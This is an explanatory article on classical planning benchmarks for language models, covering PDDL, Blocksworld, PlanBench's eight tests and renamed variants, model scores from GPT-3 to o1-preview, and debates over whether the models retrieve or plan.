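# Classical and temporal planning benchmarks for language models, and the information gathering they leave out

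## What is a planning problem, and what does the classical kind take as given?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a desired one. Planning problems include getting a delivery firm's packages from several warehouses to several addresses and having a robot fetch an object from another room. Researchers have written programs for these problems since the early 1970s and have built up a collection of formal test problems.

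Since 2022, researchers have also given these problems to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of the models in recent tests are reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of these, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, uses a variable number of "reasoning tokens" (word fragments) to search and keep track of the situation before it writes its plan.

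In almost every planning test for language models, the model receives a description of a situation, the actions it may use and a goal, then writes a plan that an ordinary program checks. Nearly all of these tests also state every relevant fact at the start, so the model never has to find anything out. This practice comes from the kind of problem the tests are based on, which planning researchers call classical.

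### Facts, actions and goals

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a benchmark for planning in language models, write a classical planning problem as a tuple:

P = ⟨D, I, G⟩

Here D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. The domain consists of a set of facts that can be true or false (the literature calls them fluents) and a set of actions. A state is a complete account of which facts are true. Each action has a precondition, which is the set of facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out. It also has add effects, the facts it makes true, and delete effects, the facts it makes false. Carrying out an action a in a state s therefore gives a new state:

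s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action leaves unchanged whatever it neither adds nor deletes. If its precondition does not hold in the current state, there is no new state. Nau's (2025) textbook slides, *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, express this with a partial transition function γ(s, a), which has no value for such pairs of state and action.

A plan is a sequence of actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) distinguishes executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable if every action's precondition holds when that action is taken. It is valid if it is executable and the final state satisfies the goal.

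The most common example is Blocksworld, a domain in which one hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. It has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from another. The facts record which block sits on which, which blocks sit on the table, which are clear (with nothing on top), what the hand holds and whether it is empty. With four blocks, there are 25 possible facts and 32 possible actions, and only 125 states can occur. Ten blocks can stand on the table in nearly 59 million arrangements.

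### One action in PDDL

Planning researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues designed it for a planning competition so that groups could share problems and compare their programs. *PDDL* (1998), their manual for an early version, describes the language as intended to express the "physics" of a domain, without any advice on how to solve problems in it. A PDDL problem consists of a domain file, which defines the facts and actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

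The group behind PlanBench printed the whole Blocksworld domain in a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). With shorter variable names, its action for taking one block off another looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
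```

The variables ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks. To unstack ?x from ?y, the hand must be empty, ?x must have nothing on top, and ?x must be on ?y. Afterwards, the hand holds ?x, and ?y is clear. The three effects that begin with "not" are the delete effects. Replacing the variables with particular blocks, say yellow and orange, gives an action that can appear in a plan.

### A problem with four blocks

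Valmeekam and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a problem small enough to solve on paper. A red block is on a blue block, and a yellow block is on an orange block. The blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand that moves the blocks is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on the red block.

Orange cannot move while yellow is on it, so the first step is to unstack yellow from orange. This action's precondition holds because the hand is empty, yellow is clear and yellow is on orange. The action deletes those three facts and adds the facts that the hand holds yellow and that orange is clear. The table shows each step of the optimal plan, with stacks listed from the bottom up.

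| Step | Action | Stacks | Hand | Clear blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | blue–red, orange–yellow | empty | red, yellow |
| 1 | unstack yellow from orange | blue–red, orange | yellow | red, orange |
| 2 | put down yellow | blue–red, orange, yellow | empty | red, orange, yellow |
| 3 | pick up orange | blue–red, yellow | orange | red, yellow |
| 4 | stack orange on red | blue–red–orange, yellow | empty | orange, yellow |

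No shorter plan exists. Getting orange from the table onto red takes a pick-up and a stack. Before that the hand has to lift yellow off and let go of it, which takes two more. Bohnet and colleagues use a general formula for Blocksworld problems whose goal blocks start in separate towers:

C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks lying on top of b. In the four-block problem the goal blocks are orange, with one block on it, and red, with none, so C = 2 + 2 = 4. (They derived it for cases where the lowest goal block stands on the table. Red stands on blue here, but it never has to move, so the count is the same.)

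GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave a six-step plan. It also began by putting yellow on the table, then continued as follows.

| Step | Action | Stacks | Hand | Clear blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | unstack red from blue | blue, orange, yellow | red | blue, orange, yellow |
| 4 | put down red | blue, orange, yellow, red | empty | all four |
| 5 | pick up orange | blue, yellow, red | orange | blue, yellow, red |
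| 6 | stack orange on red | blue, yellow, red–orange | empty | blue, yellow, orange |

Every precondition holds and orange ends up on red, so the plan is valid. Its final state differs from that of the four-step plan, but both states contain the single fact that makes up the goal. GPT-4 seems to have used a familiar strategy of clearing everything onto the table and then building. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that a much later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often did the same.

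Steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary. Nau calls a solution minimal if no actions can be removed from it and still leave a solution, shortest if no solution has fewer actions, and optimal if no solution has a lower cost. GPT-4's plan is not even minimal, because removing those two steps leaves the four-step plan.

Whether this counts against the model depends on the question. Valmeekam and colleagues scored the plan as a success when they asked for any plan that reached the goal. They also posed the same problem with each action taking one minute and asked for a plan that took as little time as possible. GPT-4 returned the same six steps and correctly added them up to six minutes. That answer is wrong for this version of the problem, because the fastest plan takes four minutes.

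### Finding a plan and checking one

A planner is a search program that computes plans from a formal description. Valmeekam and colleagues used a popular planner, Fast Downward, to produce the reference plans for their benchmark. Planning researchers distinguish satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan, from optimal planning, which requires a valid plan that minimizes a given measure, such as the number of actions. Satisficing planners such as LAMA are faster but don't guarantee an optimal plan. Optimal planning can be very slow. Bohnet and colleagues gave an optimal planner 60 seconds for each of their deliberately large Blocksworld problems, and it finished none of them.

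A validator simulates a finished plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and, at the end, the goal. The standard validator is VAL. Checking a plan takes a single pass through it, while finding one may require searching an enormous number of states. Easy checking is a large part of planning's appeal as a test, because nobody has to judge by eye whether an answer is right. It also matters because language models lack two guarantees that Corrêa and colleagues describe for classical planners: soundness (every plan returned is valid) and completeness (the planner finds a plan whenever one exists).

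An invalid plan can look correct to a reader. *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, a survey of the field by Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), explains PDDL with three blocks. A and B stand on the table and C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The survey gives a plan that a planner might produce: move C to the table, stack A on B, then pick up B and stack it on C. The fifth of the six actions, picking up B, has a false precondition because A is on top of B by then, so a validator would reject the plan at that step.

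### Local and global constraints

The same six actions solve that problem if B goes onto C before A goes onto B. The failed plan has the right actions in the wrong order, a fault that papers on planning benchmarks repeatedly distinguish from choosing the wrong actions.

A local constraint applies to a single step of a plan, and a global constraint applies to the whole plan. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, where the type of hotel room is a local constraint because it concerns one booking, and the budget is a global constraint because it concerns the entire trip. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes global constraints as ones that "restrict the entire solution space rather than any single step".

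Blocksworld has both local and global constraints. The local constraints are the preconditions, such as "the hand must be empty". The global constraint is the goal, which the steps must together achieve, and a request for an optimal plan adds another. The three-block problem shows how the goal constrains the whole plan, since each step has to leave the later steps possible. Putting A on B achieves half of the goal but blocks the other half, so a planner that takes the two halves one at a time in the wrong order gets stuck.

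Checking a precondition requires only the current state, but that state is the result of every earlier action. A model that loses track of where the yellow block went at step 2 may violate a simple precondition at step 20.

Every action in Blocksworld has an inverse, so a bad move can make a plan longer but can never put the goal out of reach. Money spent from a travel budget is harder to recover. Benchmark designers can make Blocksworld stricter by restricting the states a plan passes through. In *LexiCon* (2025), a valid plan must also satisfy rules about the sequence of states, for instance that some fact must always hold, or that one fact must hold at some point before another does. If the four-block problem required red to stay on blue throughout, the four-step plan would still be valid but GPT-4's would not.

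### What the classical kind assumes

Nau lists the simplifications that make a planning problem classical. There is one actor in a finite world that changes only when the actor does something. Every action has one certain outcome. Actions happen one after another and time is not represented, so durative actions, which last a while and overlap with others, need a richer formalism. The priced version of the four-block problem is still classical even though it counts minutes, because the minutes only add up and nothing overlaps or expires. The planner also has every fact about the current state, which is called full observability.

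Nau points out that most real environments break these assumptions, which does little harm if the resulting errors are rare and mild. The slides give the example of a service robot told to bring an object called o7 from one room to another. Its gripper may slip on the doorknob, someone may put a different object on its tray, or the robot may not know where o7 is.

PDDL's closed-world assumption makes full observability easy to write down. The initial state lists only the facts that are true, and all others are "by definition false", according to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a guide to the language. In the four-block problem, the seven listed facts therefore determine the truth of all 25, so the problem need not state that yellow is not on red. *Propositions and Inference*, a textbook chapter, uses light switches as an example. When a description leaves out a switch, the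 reader may conclude that the switch is down rather than treat its position as unknown.

Because the convention treats unstated facts as false, an accidental omission can make a problem unsolvable. The initial state that Tantakoun and colleagues print for their three blocks leaves out the fact that the arm is empty. Read strictly, the arm is then not empty but holds nothing, so it can neither pick up a block nor put one down, and the problem has no solution. Early PDDL included a flag for an open world, in which a missing fact would count as unknown, but Planning.wiki rates planner support for it as poor to none. Tests of language models also use the convention in their prompts. One prompt in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a later study using PlanBench, instructs the model to work from the given information "and no further assumptions".

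Because the facts are complete and the outcomes certain, a planner can compute the state after any sequence of actions before anyone carries out the first one, so it never needs to gather information along the way. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish actions that change the world from actions that only inspect it. The robot that does not know where o7 is needs the inspecting kind, because it faces a set of possible states (a belief state) and has to narrow it down. In the classical formalism, looking into a room would be an action with no add or delete effects. Removing it from a valid plan always leaves a valid plan, so an optimal plan never contains it if looking has a positive cost.

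## How does PlanBench test a language model?

PlanBench tests language models on classical planning problems. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version, which had 500 Blocksworld problems. Other researchers were then reporting good results on tests such as GSM8K, a set of simple mathematical word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Valmeekam and colleagues, at Arizona State University, thought these tests required too little reasoning to support the claims people were basing on them.

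### Planning or recall

Some researchers had already asked language models for plans, usually in everyday settings such as kitchens and weddings. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* explains why these plans are poor evidence that a model can plan. The prompts did not define the available actions or what each one required, so no program could check the answers, and human judges tended to accept any plan that sounded plausible. In other studies, a person kept pointing out mistakes until the plan was right, so the person may have done the planning. Models have also read a great deal about weddings, so a sensible wedding plan may come from memory.

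The group divides planning into two jobs. The first is knowing which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. The second is choosing actions and ordering them so that none interferes with another. Training on a lot of text helps with the first job, and the group argued that most reported successes had involved little else. PlanBench includes a full description of the domain in the prompt, which covers the first job, and scores the model on the second.

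### From a formal problem to a score

Programs write the questions and check the answers, so scoring involves no human judgement. To add a domain, a researcher supplies a PDDL domain file, a generator of random problems and a translator between PDDL and English. The rest of the system works for any domain.

For Blocksworld, Valmeekam and colleagues took a problem generator from the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare their planners, and added their own filters. The problems have three to five blocks, and Corrêa and colleagues point out that the optimal plans have at most 16 steps. The planner Fast Downward then computes a reference plan for each problem. Corrêa's group later used Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks.

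The translator has an English template for each kind of fact and action, and fills in the blanks with the objects' English names. If a is the red block and b the blue one, the fact (on a b) becomes "the red block is on top of the blue block". The resulting English is stiff, but each formal fact has exactly one wording.

The prompt begins with the four actions and their rules in English. Next come a worked example, made up of a problem, its plan and a tag marking the plan's end, and then the new problem. By default, the worked example is the preceding problem in the set, which can make the test easier than the designers may have intended. In the prompt for the four-block problem of the previous section, the example starts with blue on orange, and the goal is orange on blue. Its solution is to unstack blue, put it down, pick up orange and stack orange on blue. The new problem needs the same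 four kinds of action in the same order, so a model can solve it by changing the colours in the example's plan. Even GPT-3, which solved only 3 of the 500 problems in the 2022 version, solved this one.

A program then extracts the plan from the model's reply. Each action is expected on its own line, and the program either matches the line to a template or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. If it cannot find a plan, the answer counts as wrong, whereas the 2022 version excluded such answers from the evaluation. VAL then simulates the plan against the PDDL files. The plan passes or fails as a whole, though Valmeekam and colleagues list partial credit as a possible improvement.

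### The eight tests

Two of the eight tests are planning problems in the strict sense. In plan generation, the model must write a valid plan. In cost-optimal planning, which includes the timed version of the four-block problem, the plan must also have the lowest possible cost.

The second domain, Logistics, has trucks that carry packages within cities and planes that carry them between cities. Loading or unloading takes one minute, driving two and flying five. The example prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues print for this domain includes a worked example with two flights, one loading and one unloading, and wrongly gives the total time as 4 minutes instead of 12.

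The other six tests cover what the group calls simpler auxiliary tasks. In plan verification, the model must decide whether a given plan is valid. If the plan contains an impossible action, the model must also name the first one and at least one of its unmet preconditions. If the plan runs to the end but misses the goal, the model must name an unmet part of the goal. In one case, the plan for the four-block problem stops after picking up the orange block, and GPT-4 correctly replied that it was not yet on the red one.

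In the test of reasoning about plan execution, the model receives a state and a sequence of actions that can be carried out from it, and has to write out the complete resulting state rather than a plan. An answer with one wrong fact fails. In the four-block problem, six facts are true after the yellow block is taken off the orange one. GPT-4 listed all six but added that the blue block was clear, although the red block was still on top of it, so its answer failed.

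In two further tests, the worked example already contains a correct answer. The goal reformulation test keeps the example's initial state and rewrites its goal by reordering the facts, reducing a full description of the final state to a few facts, or expanding a few facts into a full description. In all three variants, the model only has to repeat the example plan. In the plan reuse test, it only has to repeat the first part of the plan. For instance, one example plan begins by unstacking the blue block from the orange block. The new goal is to be holding the blue block with everything else on the table, so the correct answer is that single action.

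The plan generalization test uses plans generated by one fixed program, such as a loop that keeps adding blocks to a tower. The model sees one of these plans and must apply its pattern to a new problem, often with more blocks than elsewhere in the benchmark. One problem starts with seven blocks on the table, and the goal is a single tower of green, cyan, silver, blue, red, black and violet, from bottom to top. GPT-4 wrote the right twelve actions in the wrong order, starting by putting blue on silver. Its plan fails at the ninth action, picking up silver, because three blocks are already on top of it.

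The last test, replanning, adds an unexpected event partway through a plan. Its design is the most relevant to information gathering, so the end of this section describes it in detail.

### Changing the names

A model might still solve Blocksworld problems from memory, because there is a lot of text online about stacking blocks. PlanBench therefore includes obfuscated versions of both domains that keep the structure but change the names. One version uses misleading words, and the other uses random strings of letters and digits. The table shows the misleading words for Blocksworld.

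| Original fact | New name | Original action | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| block is on another block | craves | pick up | attack |
| block is on the table | planet | put down | succumb |
| block is clear | province | stack | overcome |
| hand is empty | harmony | unstack | feast |
| hand holds block | pain | | |

In this version, the four-block problem starts with object a craving object b and object d craving object c, and the goal is for c to crave a. The optimal plan is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c and overcome c from a. The prompt still gives every rule, including the rule that attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony.

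A planner is indifferent to all this because it only compares symbols with one another. Let r be a renaming that gives every symbol a new name and never gives two symbols the same one. The rule for carrying out an action then becomes:

r(s′) = (r(s) − r(del(a))) ∪ r(add(a))

This is the original rule with new labels. A precondition holds in a state exactly when the renamed precondition holds in the renamed state, so every valid plan for the original problem corresponds to a valid plan for the renamed one. The names do affect a language model, because it has learned associations with "attack" and "harmony" that have nothing to do with blocks. If it worked only from the rules in the prompt, the new names would not affect its performance.

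Drew McDermott had already used this method in the first planning competition, in 1998. *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the early contests, reports that two of the six domains were logistics problems disguised with meaningless names. According to the PlanBench group, McDermott wanted to check whether the planners were truly general.

The main Blocksworld set now has 600 problems, with another 500 for plan generalization, and Logistics has 285. Goal reformulation comes in three variants, so there are ten kinds of prompt. With three sets of names for each domain, the total is 3 × (9 × 600 + 500 + 10 × 285) = 26,250 prompts, which matches the figure Valmeekam and colleagues give. The group's 2024 follow-up, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, uses a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems, both in their original form and obfuscated.

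### The first full results

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues ran all the Blocksworld tests on GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They set both models to give their most likely answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, out of 500 problems for plan generalization and 600 for every other test.

| Test | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | 34.3% | 6.8% |
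| Cost-optimal planning | 33% | 5.8% |
| Plan verification | 58.6% | 12% |
| Reasoning about plan execution | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replanning | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Plan generalization | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Plan reuse | 65.3% | 17% |
| Goal reformulation, new order | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation, full to partial | 87% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation, partial to full | 58% | 60.5% |

These scores are out of date, since the strongest models of 2026 rival planners on much larger problems. For comparison, the group gave 50 people one randomly chosen Blocksworld problem each. Of these people, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although the group had not asked for optimal plans. GPT-4's score for plan generation fell to 4.3% with the misleading words and to 2% with random strings. The group did not test people on these obfuscated versions.

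GPT-4 scored highest on goal reformulation and plan reuse, where the prompt already contains a correct answer. InstructGPT-3 matched or slightly beat GPT-4 on two of the three reformulation variants but solved only 6.8% of the ordinary planning problems. A high score on these variants is weak evidence of planning, because a model that copies the example does well.

GPT-4's lowest scores are harder to interpret. It did slightly worse at predicting the result of a given plan, which requires no search, than at writing plans. Strict scoring probably explains some of this, since a model that gets each of six facts right 83% of the time, independently, produces a fully correct state only about a third of the time. Scoring is more lenient for plan generation in one respect, because many different plans can reach the same goal.

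Another possible explanation is that the tests draw on different abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, examined this with ACPBench-Hard, a similar benchmark that has eight kinds of question and 130 questions of each kind. They tested eleven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and compared several statistical explanations of which questions each model got right. An explanation with a single planning ability did worse than one with two abilities that a model needs together:

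P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, a model with a 90% chance on one and a 20% chance on the other answers correctly 18% of the time. The first ability concerns whether a single action is possible now and what state it leads to. The second concerns the whole space of states, such as which states are reachable and which facts must become true in every successful plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second.

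PlanBench's verification and execution tests seem to depend mainly on the first ability, while plan generation seems to depend on both. But the scores in the table are not enough to confirm this, because the tests also differ in how strictly a program marks them and how much of the answer the prompt contains. In addition, Huang's group did not test GPT-4.

### Replanning after a reported change

In the replanning test, the prompt contains a problem, a valid plan for it and an account of something that went wrong during the plan. For Blocksworld, a program carries out the plan to a point where the hand holds a block, then moves that block onto another clear block chosen at random. In the four-block problem, this happens at step 3, just after the hand has picked up orange. The prompt gives the step and lists every fact that became true (orange is clear, the hand is empty, orange is on red)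 or false (red is clear, the hand holds orange).

This accident happens to achieve the goal. GPT-4 replied that no further actions were needed, which was correct.

The list of changes turns the task back into a classical planning problem. Let sₖ be the state after the last completed step, T the facts that became true and F the facts that became false. The new initial state is

I′ = (sₖ − F) ∪ T

and the model has to solve ⟨D, I′, G⟩. It needs to work out sₖ by following the original plan, but the prompt contains everything required to do so. The prompt also makes clear that something has gone wrong and that a new plan is necessary.

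A model can solve every Blocksworld problem in this test by unstacking the block from wherever it landed and then following the rest of the original plan, which is in the prompt. Unstacking exactly reverses the accident, because the hand holds the block again and the block underneath is clear again. The worked example also shows this solution. Having such a simple solution available may be why GPT-4 scored 48.1% on replanning and only 34.3% on plan generation. Logistics problems are harder to repair because the package moves from a truck or plane to a random location other than its goal, so a vehicle may have to go and fetch it.

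A robot doing the same job would get no list of changed facts. It would have to check its hand after each step, or find out when a later action failed, and it would then know only that its hand was empty. In the worked example, three other blocks are clear when the hand loses orange, so orange could be on any of them, and the robot's belief state would contain at least three possible states. The robot would have to look before it could choose the right block to unstack orange from. PlanBench's prompt includes orange's new location, which leaves only one of the three states possible.

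## What did models score on PlanBench up to 2024, and why did they fail?

From 2022 to September 2024, the group behind PlanBench tested each new generation of models on the benchmark's Blocksworld problems. Of the 600 problems, GPT-3 solved 1%, GPT-3.5 solved 6.1%, and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. For *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, the group trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems and their plans, but the model still solved only about 20% of the test set.

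Newer models have long since beaten all of these scores, but the scores still matter because they started a dispute over whether the models were planning badly or not planning at all.

### Ordinary models in September 2024

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports scores for ten ordinary language models, meaning models without the special training of reasoning models. Each model received the problems with and without a worked example, as well as the version with misleading words, called Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

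| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 47.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3 | 48.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 57.6 | 0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.1 | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 28.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 34.3 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.2 | 12.6 | 0 | 2.5 |
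| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.8 | 16.8 | no answers | no answers |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.8 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best score on ordinary Blocksworld was 62.6%, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. No model reached 5% on the Mystery version. (Gemini 1.5 Pro has no scores there because its safety filter rated the prompts as possibly dangerous and blocked the replies.)

The group also tested whether the unfamiliar names were the only difficulty. They gave GPT-4 the Mystery problems with a full dictionary of the renamed facts and actions, and the prompt suggested thinking in terms of blocks and translating the plan back at the end. Language models translate well, and GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems, so a model able to combine the two skills should have come close to 35%, but GPT-4 reached 10%.

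### o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in the same month, and the group tested it within a week. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) then added Logistics and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares on a grid. A box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out, so a single bad move can make the goal unreachable.

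| Test | Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini | Average time, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% | 56.6% | 40 s |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8% | 19.1% | 83 s |
| Blocksworld, random strings | 600 | 37.3% | 3.5% | 111 s |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% | not tested | 84 s |
| Logistics, random strings | 200 | 52% | not tested | 167 s |
| Larger Blocksworld | 110 | 23.6% | 0.9% | not reported |
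| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% | 10.9% | not reported |

The planner Fast Downward solved every problem in the first five rows. The group's two papers give Fast Downward's average time on Blocksworld as 0.265 and 0.12 seconds, so o1-preview was about 150 to 340 times slower. o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running Fast Downward on a personal computer cost practically nothing.

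The larger Blocksworld problems had 6 to 20 blocks and needed plans of 20 to 40 steps. Most of those o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. One of the group's printed examples starts with six blocks in a single tower, a, c, e, f, b, d from the bottom up. The goal is the tower e, f, a, c, b, d, which takes 20 actions to build. o1-preview wrote a 22-action plan that moves d to the table, then picks up b and stacks it on c while e is still on top of c. This violates a local constraint, so the plan fails at its fourth action.

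The group also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal, such as c on d when d must also be on c. Earlier models almost never identified these problems as unsolvable. o1-preview correctly labelled 27% of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19%, and gave a full plan for the other 54%. In one case, its response counted a goal condition as met because the condition had been true at some point during the plan.

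When the names were random strings, o1-preview labeled 16% of the unsolvable problems impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones. That label was therefore weak evidence that a problem had no solution.

### The retrieval argument

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives the group's explanation of why ordinary models fail.

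1. A language model spends the same time on each token, however hard the question is. Some questions about whether a statement follows from a set of axioms would keep any correct procedure running forever, yet a model asked for a yes or no replies as quickly as usual. It therefore cannot be reasoning its way to the answer.
2. The model's answers must come from something like memory. It does not store its training text word for word but reconstructs what is likely to follow, which the group calls "approximate retrieval".
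3. Memory can supply knowledge about actions, but ordering them so that none undoes what another needs requires search.
4. Models should therefore succeed when a problem resembles something in their training text or when its actions do not interfere with one another. They should fail when neither is true.
5. Checking a plan takes less computation than finding one, but this does not help a system that retrieves its answers instead of computing them. Models should therefore be no better at checking plans than at writing them.

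The group believes the fourth step also explains the successes other researchers had reported on tasks with a single goal or a forgiving environment.

The first step of the argument is the weakest. Constant time per token limits a model that has to answer immediately, but a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues mention this in a footnote and reply that asking for step-by-step reasoning changes the original prompt. That reply limits the argument to models that answer without such reasoning, but the paper's title refers to language models in general.

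The best evidence for retrieval is the collapse in scores on Mystery Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* gives more mixed support. It rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under relaxed rules, ignoring first delete effects, then preconditions, then both. More plans passed, as expected if GPT-4 knew the right actions but could not handle the interference between them. But about 39% still failed when both were ignored. Under those conditions every action is possible and nothing is ever undone, so a plan can fail only if it leaves out an action needed to make some goal fact true.

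### Other explanations for the failures

GPT-4 and o1-preview both scored lower when the names in Blocksworld were replaced with random strings than when they were replaced with misleading words, as in Mystery Blocksworld (2% against 4.3% for GPT-4, and 37.3% against 52.8% for o1-preview). This suggests that misleading words weren't the main reason the models failed. However, random strings add their own difficulty, since the model has to copy sixteen-character codes exactly, and the prompt format also changed for o1-preview. The results show that the models depended on meaningful names, but not whether they needed the names to recall plans or just to keep the facts apart.

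Prompt format greatly affected the scores. Removing the worked example raised Llama 3 70B from 12.6% to 34.2% and lowered Gemini 1 Pro from 11.3% to 0.5%. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems in English but only 12.5% of the same problems in PDDL. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) put 16 solved examples in a PDDL prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then solved 49.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 22.3% of a Mystery version. Ordinary models could therefore do better than the scores below 5% in the September 2024 table. The higher scores might still reflect retrieval, because 16 examples give a model more patterns to copy.

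PlanBench's standard prompt without an example also asks for only the actions, so an ordinary model has to commit to its first step before it has written anything about the later ones. To let GPT-4 write more, the group gave it an example that showed the state before and after each action and explained why the action was possible. GPT-4's score rose only from 34.3% to 35.6% on Blocksworld and from 4.3% to 9% on Mystery Blocksworld.

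*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), by members of the same group, concludes that such prompts help only when the example closely matches the problem. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) instead attributes the failures to the form of the reasoning. Step-by-step examples encourage a model to reason in a straight line, while planning often requires trying an option, abandoning it and going back. On this view, the prompts gave GPT-4 more room to reason but didn't encourage it to search. Huang and colleagues later ran the same open models with reasoning switched off and on, under an identical system prompt. Longer reasoning mostly improved the models' judgement of single actions (see the previous section).

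Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, looked at which parts of the prompt influence a model's plan. They removed one part at a time and measured how much less likely each word of the plan became:

S = P(word | full prompt, plan so far) − P(word | prompt without that part, plan so far)

The domain rules had an influence score below 25 for every model, on a scale where 100 means that one part of the prompt dominates. The question, which contains the goal, also lost influence as the plan went on. This could help explain why longer plans fail more often, but not why the influence declines.

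A simpler experiment by Xie and colleagues tests more directly for retrieval. When they deleted the rules from the Blocksworld prompt, the score of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 38.8% to 9.8%. A model that merely recalled Blocksworld plans would not have needed the rules, so this model must have been using them. Removing the rules had little or no effect on two much smaller models that had first been trained on 100 solved problems. Qwen2-7B scored 45.4% with or without the rules, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.4% with them and 45.8% without. Learned patterns explain these two models' results better than planning from the rules does.

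o1-preview's jump on PlanBench is the hardest result to fit into the retrieval argument. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues reply that o1 is a new kind of system, an "approximate reasoner" and not an approximate retriever. They also acknowledge that they can only guess how it works, because OpenAI had released few details. Their guess is a language model, probably a modified GPT-4o, with extra training to produce useful chains of reasoning. If this is right, each token still takes a constant time, and the improvement comes from how many tokens the model writes and how it learned to choose them. The retrieval argument then describes how ordinary models were trained and used in 2024, not a limit on language models as such. The same applies to the failures on long plans, some of which may be due to an apparent cap on o1-preview's reasoning tokens.

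### Can a model check its own plans?

The claim that models check plans no better than they write them is easier to test. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* A separate prompt asked GPT-4 whether each plan was correct. If it found a mistake, its criticism was added to the planning prompt for another attempt, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans and 88 when the validator VAL checked them.

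The paper emphasised that GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans among its final answers. That figure makes GPT-4 look like a worse checker than it was, because the loop stopped as soon as it approved a plan. Nearly all final plans were therefore approved ones, and the count leaves out every bad plan it had rejected earlier.

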